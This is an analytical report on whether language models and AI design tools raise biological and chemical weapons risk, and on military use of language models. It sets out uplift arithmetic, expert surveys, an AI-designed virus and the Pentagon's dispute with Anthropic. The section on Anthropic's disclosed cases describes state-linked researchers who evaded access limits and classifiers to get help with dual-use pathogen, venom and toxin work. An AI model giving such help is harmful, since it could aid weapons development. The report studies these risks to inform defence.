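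By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, had found that they scored above its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the same models still struggled to complete a biological design task from beginning to end. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. A weapons effort is a long sequence of tasks, so difficulty joining steps together would matter more to an attacker than a high score on separate questions. That weakness may not last, given how fast AI agents have improved at long tasks in other fields.

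### Why small chances could matter

Even supporters of this view expect most novices to fail, but a small chance of success for each could add up over many attempts. If *n* people each make one attempt, and each has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people try, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If a model raises each person's chance tenfold, to one in 10,000, the chance of at least one success rises to about 9.5%, even though each person would still almost certainly fail.

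The argument depends heavily on *n*, the number of people who would make a serious attempt, which is far smaller than the number of people without laboratory training. With ten attempts instead of 1,000, and the same improved odds, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1%. Anyone who thinks very few people want to start an epidemic can therefore accept that models give a large uplift and still expect no attack. Models might also increase *n* by persuading people that a plan they would once have dismissed is feasible, but nobody knows by how much.

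The formula also treats the attempts as independent. People who rely on the same model may get the same mistaken advice and fail at the same point, which would make at least one success less likely than the formula suggests. But an improved model would help all of them at once.

### Who shares the worry

A survey published in September 2026 gives some idea of what American security officials think. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 people, most of whom had worked for the US government. In a widely quoted result, 70% thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years.

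Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, attribute the 70% figure to more than 100 experts, but only 25 people answered the survey's optional section on chemical and biological weapons, so 70% is about 17 people. Only 33%, about eight people, said that AI was already increasing the risk. Another 37% said that it would within two to three years, and 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so.

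Even for a random sample of 25, the margin of error on a figure of 70% would be about 18 percentage points either way. The institute instead recruited people through professional networks and referrals from participants, and it acknowledges that those who already regard AI as an important issue are probably overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

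The written answers are more informative than the percentages. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report broad agreement among respondents that the main danger is a lower barrier for less skilled people and states, and that biology is more worrying than chemistry. Of those who answered, 52% expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, and 12% expected the reverse. But respondents disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes were the main threat, and about what a model's skill at design means in practice. One called designing pathogens "neat and exciting and scary" but thought it much less important than growing, storing and spreading them.

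The sceptics' argument has supporters even in this small group. In the institute's commentary, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one contributor remarks that the survey shows more agreement about the risk than they usually hear from people with wet-lab experience or from builders of biological AI models. Security officials may know more about people who want to cause harm, while biologists know more about how often experiments fail. A survey of opinion cannot establish what a model enables a novice to do.

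Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, is the most senior public official to voice this concern recently. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that, in his annual speech on 13 October 2026, he described terrorists developing biological weapons, or even creating new pathogens, as the greatest concern about the misuse of AI. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes his concern that AI might give "comparatively low sophistication actors" a "capability uplift" unless governments set up effective guardrails.

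McCallum said that AI could help people make destructive biological weapons but had not yet done so. MI5 has caught would-be attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but this is not evidence that AI has brought any of them close to a biological weapon.

Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, quotes McCallum as saying, "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation". His warning deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because MI5 sees secret intelligence about what terrorists are trying to do, though the public cannot check the evidence behind it. McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, based at MI5, to "separate the bluster from the realities". The centre draws on the AI Security Institute's technical knowledge, which a security service would need to judge whether a suspect's plan could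 work.

Anthropic has provided some evidence about actual users. In September 2026 it disclosed five cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that two of the cases involved researchers seeking help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses to study them. Anthropic did not regard the five cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It was more concerned about dual-use research with links to "state actors of concern", who routinely get round its access controls.

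Anthropic can monitor only its own customers, so its records would not include a novice using an open-weight model at home. Still, the misuse that most worried the company involved institutions with trained staff, who can test a model's advice in a laboratory and recognise when it is wrong.

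## The view that states and trained specialists gain the most

Some analysts expect language models to help governments and trained scientists more than novices, and sooner. If they are right, a safeguard that stops only novices would not stop the people who could do the most harm.

### Why training makes a model more useful

Specialists ask models better questions because they can describe a problem as clearly as the Virology Capabilities Test does, which beginners often cannot do.

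Specialists also catch mistakes, which makes a large difference over a long task. Suppose a task needs ten pieces of advice, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Someone who follows all the advice has about a 35% chance of success (0.9¹⁰). A specialist who corrects four out of five mistakes reduces the error rate to 2% per step and has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰).

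The numbers are invented, and people can often recover from a mistake, but the example shows how a flawed model can help a specialist and still be too unreliable for a novice. The gap narrows as models improve. If the model is right 99% of the time, the novice's chance of success rises to about 90% and the specialist's to about 98%. So the argument is more convincing about who benefits first than about who benefits in the end, at least where advice is the only obstacle.

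Anyone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon usually faces practical obstacles as well as a lack of knowledge. A research institute has equipment, technicians and lawful reasons to order supplies, so it has overcome many of the practical obstacles before anyone there uses a chatbot.

People who know a subject well have less to learn from a model, so their uplift may be small when measured as a ratio. But a small ratio can still mean a large change if the starting chance of success is high. In a hypothetical example, a model raises a specialist team's chance of success from 20% to 30% and a novice's from 0.01% to 0.1%. The team's uplift is only 1.5, compared with 10 for the novice, but its chance has risen by 10 percentage points, while the novice's has risen by less than 0.1 points.

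Specialists are also beginners outside their own fields. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gives three examples of weapons efforts that a chatbot might have helped. Aum Shinrikyo's lead biologist had a doctorate in virology but misunderstood something basic about the bacterium he was growing. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a microbiologist who specialised in food production. Researchers in Iraq's state programme had trouble with one of the later stages. Sandbrink uses these examples to argue that language models lower barriers, but none of these people was a novice, so the examples support the view that specialists gain the most at least as well. Whether a chatbot would have helped is a guess, though, and Sandbrink accepts that Aum also failed for other reasons.

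His account of tacit knowledge also suggests that trained people would gain more. He expects a model to help little with bodily skill, such as the muscle memory needed to handle a pipette. He expects it to help more with small adjustments that people can describe but haven't written down, and with problems that require knowledge from several fields. Trained scientists already have the bodily skill, so a model could supply much of what they lack.

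Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would dispute part of this, since she argues that no one could dictate a team's communal knowledge to a machine. The two arguments are partly about different kinds of knowledge. A model trained on a wide range of texts can provide a virologist with information a chemist would know, but it cannot provide a plant's staff with what another team learned about its own equipment and never recorded, which was the difficulty at Stepnogorsk.

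AI might help states most by making it easier to keep their work secret. According to Sandbrink, the Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. If AI systems did the work of several specialists, the leaders of a covert programme could tell fewer people about it. A model could also give isolated staff some of the advice they cannot ask colleagues for. But using a foreign company's chatbot creates a new risk of exposure, because the company may be able to read the conversations.

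### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The article in which Sandbrink made these arguments also introduced the term "biological design tool". Its main point is the contrast between diffusion and amplification. In Sandbrink's terms, language models widen access, while design tools raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst outcome anyone could cause. He set out the four combinations in a table, simplified here.

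| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can do what only a few could do before |
| **With design tools** | The few who could already cause harm can cause worse harm | More people can cause worse harm |

This distinction explains why someone can worry about specialists without thinking that chatbots teach them much. A state laboratory may not need a chatbot's instruction, but it might want a pathogen that behaves in a way no natural one does. Sandbrink thought design tools might eventually allow pathogens much worse than anything in nature. He considered their use by terrorists unlikely, because very few people have the motive and the work would still take a lot of skill, time and money.

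He also responds to the sceptics' point that most governments see little military use in biological weapons. He agrees that this was true in the past. The United States never put the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s into its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might harm its own troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it was unsure they would work and feared retaliation. But those reasons depend partly on technology. If design tools made the effects more predictable or easier to confine to a target, some governments might change their minds.

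That argument depends on a condition that nobody has publicly shown AI can meet. Better design would not remove the fear of retaliation. A government would also need to trust a computer's prediction about the weapon, because it could hardly test the weapon in the open without revealing the programme.

Sandbrink called the risks he described "still largely speculative". In 2023 design tools could produce only proteins with fairly simple, single functions, although he expected them to move on to whole organisms. The number of tools has since grown quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The count is a poor measure of danger because many of the tools only classify or interpret data, but it shows that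 access is not confined to a few rich countries.

### AI agents that operate design tools

Sandbrink expected language models and design tools to converge. He thought that language models would let people use design tools by typing ordinary sentences, that AI assistants would help turn designs into physical material, and that language models might eventually become better at design than the specialised tools.

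By July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was treating the combination of AI agents and design tools as a separate risk. An agent can run a design tool, interpret the output, revise the request and run the tool again. This saves the user from having to learn how the tools work, even if the agent knows no new biology.

AI agents blur the distinction between helping non-experts and extending what experts can do, because the same agent can do both. For an expert, it can search more designs, combine several tools and reduce the trial and error that slows biological engineering. The Frontier Model Forum adds that sophisticated groups, including states, may value AI agents because using them could make an effort harder to detect or trace.

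The division into novices and world-class specialists overlooks a large group in between, biologists who are competent in a laboratory but cannot program. They have the facilities to act on a design but have lacked the computing skill to produce one. An AI agent that does the computing would help them immediately, whereas a novice with the same design would still have no way to make or test it.

The evidence for all this is thin so far. The Frontier Model Forum describes its concerns as preliminary and bases them on conversations with experts, many from its member companies. The tests by Lee and colleagues covered only choosing tools and starting to use them.

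### The AI-designed virus

In August 2026, Samuel King and colleagues in a Stanford-led team published a paper in *Science* on new viruses they had designed with generative AI. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) describes this as the first time anyone had used AI to create an organism never seen in nature.

The researchers used a genome language model, which learns from DNA sequences much as an ordinary language model learns from text. It learns which sequences tend to follow others and can then write out the DNA of a whole virus. Because the model produces only a sequence, the team had the DNA made and tested the results in a laboratory. The viruses infect bacteria, and the researchers hope to use such viruses against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The OECD's *AI Used to Create Novel Viruses Raises Biosecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of harm from AI, classes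 the work as a hazard rather than an incident because it could plausibly lead to harm but has caused none.

A virus that infects bacteria is very different from one that could cause a human epidemic. According to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, the model performed poorly when researchers tested it on proteins from viruses that infect humans. *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence*, from the educational group InnovATEBIO, asks whether the method is just a faster version of what evolution and existing laboratory techniques already do.

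Sandbrink wrote in June 2023 that design tools were limited to simple proteins. The Stanford team first released its paper in September 2025, as Scientific American points out, so his forecast about whole organisms began to come true in a little over two years, for a very simple kind of organism. The people who achieved it were experts with a working laboratory, and this view predicts that such people will succeed first. Scientific American quotes Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, as saying that future AI agents might coach non-experts in biological design, but that has yet to happen.

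The work also exposed a gap in the rules. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that the US National Institutes of Health had just barred experiments that make biological agents more harmful. The policy does not forbid work done only on a computer unless it involves an "entity of concern". Officials can easily place smallpox in that category, but scientists have no agreed way to judge the risk of a virus that never existed before, a problem Dr Hanke raised in an interview with Zimmer.

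### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's disclosures of September 2026 are the most detailed public evidence about trained scientists who may be using language models for dangerous work. Tests showed that the company's 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It therefore released the most capable of them, notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions.

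The table sets out the five cases by field. In every one, the users evaded limits on who may use Claude.

| Field | Who was involved | What they used Claude for | Model | What the classifiers blocked | How much help Claude gave, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | A service for dozens of life scientists; the project had a state sponsor and a planned site at a military institute | A grant application, then editing of research documents | Not named | Every exchange about the application | None with the application; editorial help later |
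| Influenza | A researcher at a credible institution outside the United States | Literature, study design, data analysis and writing | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the weakest class | High-risk work on stronger models | Limited and mainly clerical |
| Poxviruses | A grant applicant at a state-associated disease laboratory | A complete grant application | Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model | Nothing | A full draft in about an hour; no estimate of its effect |
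| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A reference collection and design software | Not named | Very little | No separate estimate |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Computer-based design and progress reports | Not named | Very little | No separate estimate |

According to Anthropic, its classifiers stopped the virology application and confined the influenza researcher to weak models, but the other three projects went ahead largely unhindered until the company found and banned the accounts. The operator of the virology service was back within days of being banned. Some newspaper reports gave the impression that the company had stopped all this work as it happened, including Volz's *New York Times* story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, at least in its headline.

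Anthropic says it designed its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so they did not block the venom and toxin projects. Research on new compounds, which might become medicines or poisons, falls outside that purpose. The company concludes that a classifier cannot reliably tell what such users intend, and it wants to reserve the most advanced biological help for people whose identity and institution it has checked.

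The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project was at an early stage, but Anthropic thinks the research group probably had physical samples of the virus. The models were weak, yet a specialist evidently found them worth weeks of effort, which fits the idea that expertise makes up for a model's faults. Anthropic calls the help "primarily clerical" but includes study design under that description, and most scientists would consider designing a study much more than clerical work.

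The poxvirus grant application shows how much more a stronger model can take on. Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and the fallback plans. The applicant's laboratory had high-containment facilities, so it could have carried out the work. But the case contains no evidence that Claude's plan was good, that the applicant won the grant, or that anyone did the experiments.

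Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company did not say how many had that potential. The search covered only state institutions, so it cannot show whether states misuse language models more often than private groups do.

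### What the five cases prove

Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, reviewed the cases before publication. He told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reviewed them. She said the cases gave real-world support to fears that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

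Weber goes further than Anthropic, which calls the people involved "working scientists" and does not say they intended harm. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He did find such research at a military institution concerning.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thinks it would be a leap to infer a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder that the pathogens involved already threaten public health in parts of the world, so there are ordinary reasons to study them. The American military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge a project, he would want to know what the researcher had published, who paid for the work, what else the institution did, and whether there was other evidence of an active weapons programme in that country.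 His point about natural pathogens does not apply to the venom project, but that project's declared goal was to develop medicines.

State funding is also weak evidence, because governments pay for a large share of ordinary science. Anthropic describes a link to a state institution or programme in four of the five cases, but most academic biology probably has a similar link.

The strongest reason for suspicion is that the researchers hid their identities. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but it could also mean that scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable wanted the best tools for their careers. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously also said the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already have.

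Bayes' rule shows how far the concealment should move an observer:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of concealment in a weapons project ÷ chance of concealment in an ordinary one).

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 such projects serves a weapons programme, and that weapons researchers are twice as likely as others to hide their identity. Learning that a project's researchers hid their identity would then raise the chance that it serves a weapons programme from 1% to only about 2%. For an observer who had put the chance at 50%, it would rise to about 67%. Weber and Koblentz could therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still reach very different conclusions, because they may start from different beliefs about the countries concerned.

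Anthropic argues that the innocent appearance of the work should not reassure anyone. Sophisticated actors know that AI companies are watching, so they keep their requests plausible, and some researchers may not know what their work is for. Most scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The history is sound, but the argument makes the suspicion difficult to disprove, because if a weapons project would look like ordinary science, an investigator can learn very little from appearances about whether a project is innocent.

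The cases also do not measure uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. Only a trial with trained participants could give a proper comparison. Claude does not seem to have been essential to the virology project, since the research advanced after the classifiers had blocked help with the application. The scientists may have relied on their own knowledge or on another company's model. Anthropic says that Claude's help across its dual-use cases ranged from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration", but it does not say how much faster anyone worked.

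Outsiders cannot check any of this. The company withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims and did not want to expose people who might be innocent. That is a decent reason, but readers must then rely on the company's judgement about what the conversations meant. Weber and Monarez saw the report before its release, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they examined the underlying records. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic publishes claims "that cannot be verified" and that journalists repeat them without question. Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their products are.

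Anthropic has interests at stake. The cases make its models look valuable to serious scientists, and its recommendation of checked access would favour companies that can afford to run such a scheme. But it also admitted that banned users returned, that a strong model drafted a full application for a customer it did not know, and that three of the five projects had passed through its classifiers. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left out these embarrassing details. Their inclusion makes the basic facts more believable, but it does not show what the researchers intended.

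So the cases support a narrower claim than Weber's. Trained scientists at state-linked institutions want American models enough to evade the rules, and safeguards aimed at novices often do not stop them. In the same report, Anthropic described people using Claude for work on missiles, drones and other conventional weapons, but it described no weapons work as explicit as this in the biological cases.

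### What the US government says about state programmes

Public evidence from governments is even sparser. The U.S. State Department's annual arms-control compliance report (2025), published in April 2025, covers 2024, and the department does not appear to have released a 2026 edition. The department assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, but the report's entries on these three countries do not mention AI.

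The U.S. State Department mentions AI only in the report's entry on China, writing that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. This is a weak judgement about ability, since the same could be said of any country with competent biologists and internet access. The Washington Times (2025) reported it as a statement that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", which the State Department's text does not support.

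Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons", and that the United States must therefore keep its best models from their researchers. Public findings support his claim about Russia and North Korea. His claim about China goes beyond what the U.S. government has said in public, though he may know of secret evidence. The State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated it, and raises concerns about later research on toxins.

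The department defines a state programme as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire or develop biological agents for use as weapons. The Anthropic cases leave open whether such a programme was involved, because a researcher's conversations with a chatbot would rarely show whether a country's leaders had approved the work. Even governments with spies and satellites have trouble identifying these programmes. The U.S. State Department says it remains difficult to separate some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work that the treaty prohibits.

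The lack of references to AI is weak evidence that these programmes do not use it. The report covers a year in which models were much less capable, and it notes that further information may exist at a higher level of classification. A state can also run open-weight models and design tools on its own computers, where no American company would see the activity. Public sources therefore cannot show whether any weapons programme has gained from AI.

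The gain to states might still be modest. According to an article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of a US nuclear weapons laboratory, AI can lower some barriers, but the biggest practical bottlenecks are real-world testing and delivery. States have armed forces, test sites and money, so they are better placed than any terrorist group to get through those stages. But language models and design tools help least there, and better software will not let a state test a weapon without being caught.

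## The view that armed forces should use language models, and the objections

Governments that fear hostile weapons programmes also want language models for their own forces. In the foreword to the US Army's 2026 biodefence strategy, former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wrote that biotechnology and AI are "dramatically lowering the barrier to engineering biological weapons". *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials behind the strategy want AI to help the Army detect such threats sooner.

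Supporters argue mainly that language models would help armed forces respond sooner. An outbreak first appears as scattered signs, such as a few more sick soldiers than usual at one base or an odd reading from an air sampler, and nobody can read every report that arrives. If infections double every three days, a force that notices the outbreak six days sooner will have a quarter as many cases when it starts to respond.

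The other argument is that opponents will use language models anyway. In September 2026 Anthropic described six cases in which people used Claude for work connected with conventional weapons, of which three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases, the users worked on the weapons themselves. A group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Freelancers in Russia wrote software for a swarm of attack drones. One user in China drafted a proposal for a naval defence system, and another built software for planning attacks on air defences, at one point with targets in Taiwan. In the other two cases, users bought restricted goods or collected intelligence on a foreign weapon. The cases show that armed groups and defence researchers find language models worth using, but because the weapons developers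 already had expertise and access to hardware, it is unclear how much the models improved the results.

### What is in use and what is only planned

The US military has published the most about its own use. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security work. The Pentagon's general chatbot service, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The service offered Google's Gemini before it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Three million people have access to it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*.

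Few of the uses specific to chemical and biological defence have got as far.

| Task | Stage by late 2026 | Programme or example |
|---|---|---|
| Searching technical literature | In use through general chatbots | GenAI.mil |
| Work on vaccines and antidotes | Proposed | A US request for ideas, October 2025 |
| Combining sensor, medical and intelligence reports | In development | The US Army's 2026 biodefence strategy |
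| Judging whether an outbreak or release was deliberate | Proposed | – |
| Training | Under study | NATO research group IST-207, on military uses of language models in general |
| Intelligence summaries | In use | Models in US classified systems, including Maven |
| Planning operations | In use and on trial | US Army and Marine Corps |
| Wargaming | On trial | A US Air Force project announced in 2024 |

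### Help with chemical and biological defence

Language models are best suited to the first task, searching and summarising, because it is work with text. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Johansson and Riihonen asked Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, what armed forces could do with it, and tried out some of its suggestions. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, it gave a different list of suitable documents for no apparent reason, and they saw this inconsistency as a major obstacle to military use. A model's account of its own abilities is poor evidence, and although the summaries are better evidence, there were only a few of them and the model is now old.

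A summary's omissions may matter more to a defence scientist than its mistakes. The scientist can check a false statement about an antidote against the original paper, but may not know to look for the one trial in which the antidote failed if the summary leaves it out.

Researchers cannot expose volunteers to chemical or biological weapons to see whether a vaccine or antidote works, so they depend on animals, cell cultures and calculation. In October 2025 the Pentagon office that develops chemical and biological defences asked companies about methods that could replace or supplement traditional drug testing, including computer models and AI. The notice, the Department of Defense's *JPEO-CBRND EB New Approach Methods (NAMs) RFI* (2025), was a request for information, which comes before any contract. Specialised models would probably make most of the predictions, but a language model could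 read the literature, write the analysis code and operate the other tools.

The Army's plan for combining reports is more advanced. Lieutenant Colonel David Kingery, who led work on the strategy, told Vincent of an effort to combine data from environmental monitoring, clinics, logistics and intelligence, and to use AI for early analysis, with a human always involved. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* that the Army wants to be able to fight in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035.

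Kingery and his colleagues discussed AI in general, and a language model would do only part of this job. Ordinary statistical software can detect an unusual rise in fevers. A language model can turn written material, such as a doctor's notes or a report in another language, into entries that the software can count.

Deciding whether someone caused an outbreak on purpose is harder than detecting the outbreak. Investigators must compare at least three explanations, a natural outbreak, an accident and an attack, and early evidence often fits all of them. A model could set out what each explanation predicts and which missing fact would best distinguish them, but it could not supply that fact, which might be a laboratory result or an intercepted message. A government that already had a suspect would also be tempted to accept a confident answer from the model.

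Of these uses, training is the one where a model's mistakes matter least, because an instructor can correct a silly answer. However, a trainee who learns a wrong medical fact may rely on it in the field. A model can play a frightened patient, a hostile commander or a journalist as often as a unit wants to practise. Johansson and Riihonen see some value in its unpredictability, since real opponents don't always behave logically.

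Al Mauroni, who co-wrote *Possible Is Not Plausible*, doubts that the Army needs a grand new approach. In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (Mauroni, 2026), he complains that people exaggerate biological threats, ignore how the government already deals with them, and promote ideas that "sound impressive but ultimately change nothing". That is a fair warning about strategies, which are easy to write, but a weak argument against a tool that reads clinic reports. Soldiers catch natural diseases too, so the tool would be useful even if nobody ever attacked.

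### Intelligence, planning and office work

The US military already uses language models outside chemical and biological defence. The Pentagon runs commercial models on classified networks and inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield and intelligence data. The US Army and Marine Corps had earlier adopted models to help with battle planning, and the Air Force had started a project to use them in wargames (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*).

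Much of the daily use is routine office work. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports for lawmakers. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. Another said that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not be connected to other software or to an inbox.

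These remarks explain why the number of users is a bad measure of benefit. Some people use the service because their boss insists, and others find it too limited to help much. Oliverio (2026) says in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the military's version of ChatGPT handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. An analyst assessing a suspected chemical attack would probably also need secret reports, which would require a different system.

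### What the suppliers allow

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use of ChatGPT in January 2024. Anthropic also loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, using the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused this term in February. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it.

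On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was weighing its options. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent in September that the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned chemical or biological defence, but the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause applies to it too. The clause does not permit making chemical or biological weapons, because that is illegal. Protective research is legal, and under the clause the government, rather than the supplier, would mainly decide which research was protective. Technical safeguards are a separate obstacle, because a model that refuses questions about dangerous viruses also refuses them from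 an army vaccine laboratory, unless the supplier makes an exception.

Michael thinks the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading company changes so often. Having several suppliers protects the military if it has a dispute with one of them or if one model falls behind. It also requires more testing, because a unit that knows where one model goes wrong cannot assume that its replacement will fail in the same places. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he did not say which model made the fewest errors.

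### A false report of a chemical attack

An example shows the danger in a summary. Suppose that, after shelling, a headquarters receives three messages from the same area. A chemical detector has sounded. A medic has four soldiers with sore eyes and coughs, and writes "possible exposure, given the alarm". A drone operator, told to look for a cloud because of the alarm, sees one. In fact, a shell has set fire to a warehouse, and smoke from the stored goods has irritated the soldiers and triggered the detector.

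A language model reads the messages and writes: "Chemical attack confirmed by three sources."

The first error is counting the three messages as three independent pieces of evidence. They are worth much less than that, because the alarm influenced both the medic and the drone operator. The second error is dropping the word "possible". In the text that models learn from, the words "chemical attack" often follow mentions of shelling, a cloud and sore eyes, so a model is likely to continue the summary with those words.

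A rough calculation shows that the estimated probability of an attack depends heavily on how many of the messages are independent reports. Suppose the odds of a chemical attack were 1 to 99 before the messages arrived, and that an independent report is five times as likely after a chemical attack as after ordinary shelling. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%. If the messages amount to only one independent report, the odds are 5 to 99, or about 5%, and neither probability is nearly high enough to confirm an attack.

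Several people could catch the mistake. The medic knows how tentative the note was. A chemical defence specialist would want a second type of test or a sample. An intelligence officer could open the original messages and notice that two of them mention the alarm. But each would need to see the summary alongside the originals and have time to compare them. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to trust automated systems too much. If an AI agent uses the summary to draft a list of possible responses, the commander may be choosing between responses to an attack that never took place.

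The consequences depend on what the commander does first. Ordering troops to put on masks is sensible even if the chance of a chemical attack is only 5%, because they can take them off. Treating soldiers for a poison they have not been exposed to may harm them. A public accusation is hard to withdraw, and retaliation cannot be undone. Even masks could cause trouble, because an army that plans to use chemical weapons also protects its own troops first. Opposing soldiers who see the masks may conclude that a chemical attack is coming and prepare for one.

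Supporters can fairly reply that exhausted staff officers also count the same rumour three times. A model could be told to quote its sources, keep every "possible" from the original reports and list innocent explanations. It should be judged by whether a headquarters makes fewer serious mistakes with it than without it, which organisers can test using staged reports to which they know the answers. The US military already holds suitable events. *JSTO’s SCOUT 26 Forges Future of CBRN Defense* (Bunja, 2026) describes a week in March 2026 when more than 100 service members, scientists and industry experts tried out new defensive technology in realistic scenarios. A fair test would also count real attacks that the model played down, since a system tuned never to raise a false alarm will miss some.

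### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly studied a later step, in which a model recommends what a country should do. In the experiment by Shrivastava and colleagues, five models advised an American president during a fictional confrontation with China over Taiwan. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They wrote their advice freely, whereas models in earlier experiments had to choose from a list of options.

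The researchers asked each model the same question 20 times and compared every answer with every other, which makes 190 pairs. A program estimated how similar the two answers in each pair were in meaning, on a scale from about 0 to 1. The inconsistency score was the average of

1 − similarity

across all the pairs. They repeated this 20 times for each model. To learn what the scores meant, they also measured texts that they had altered on purpose. Replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of real differences in content.

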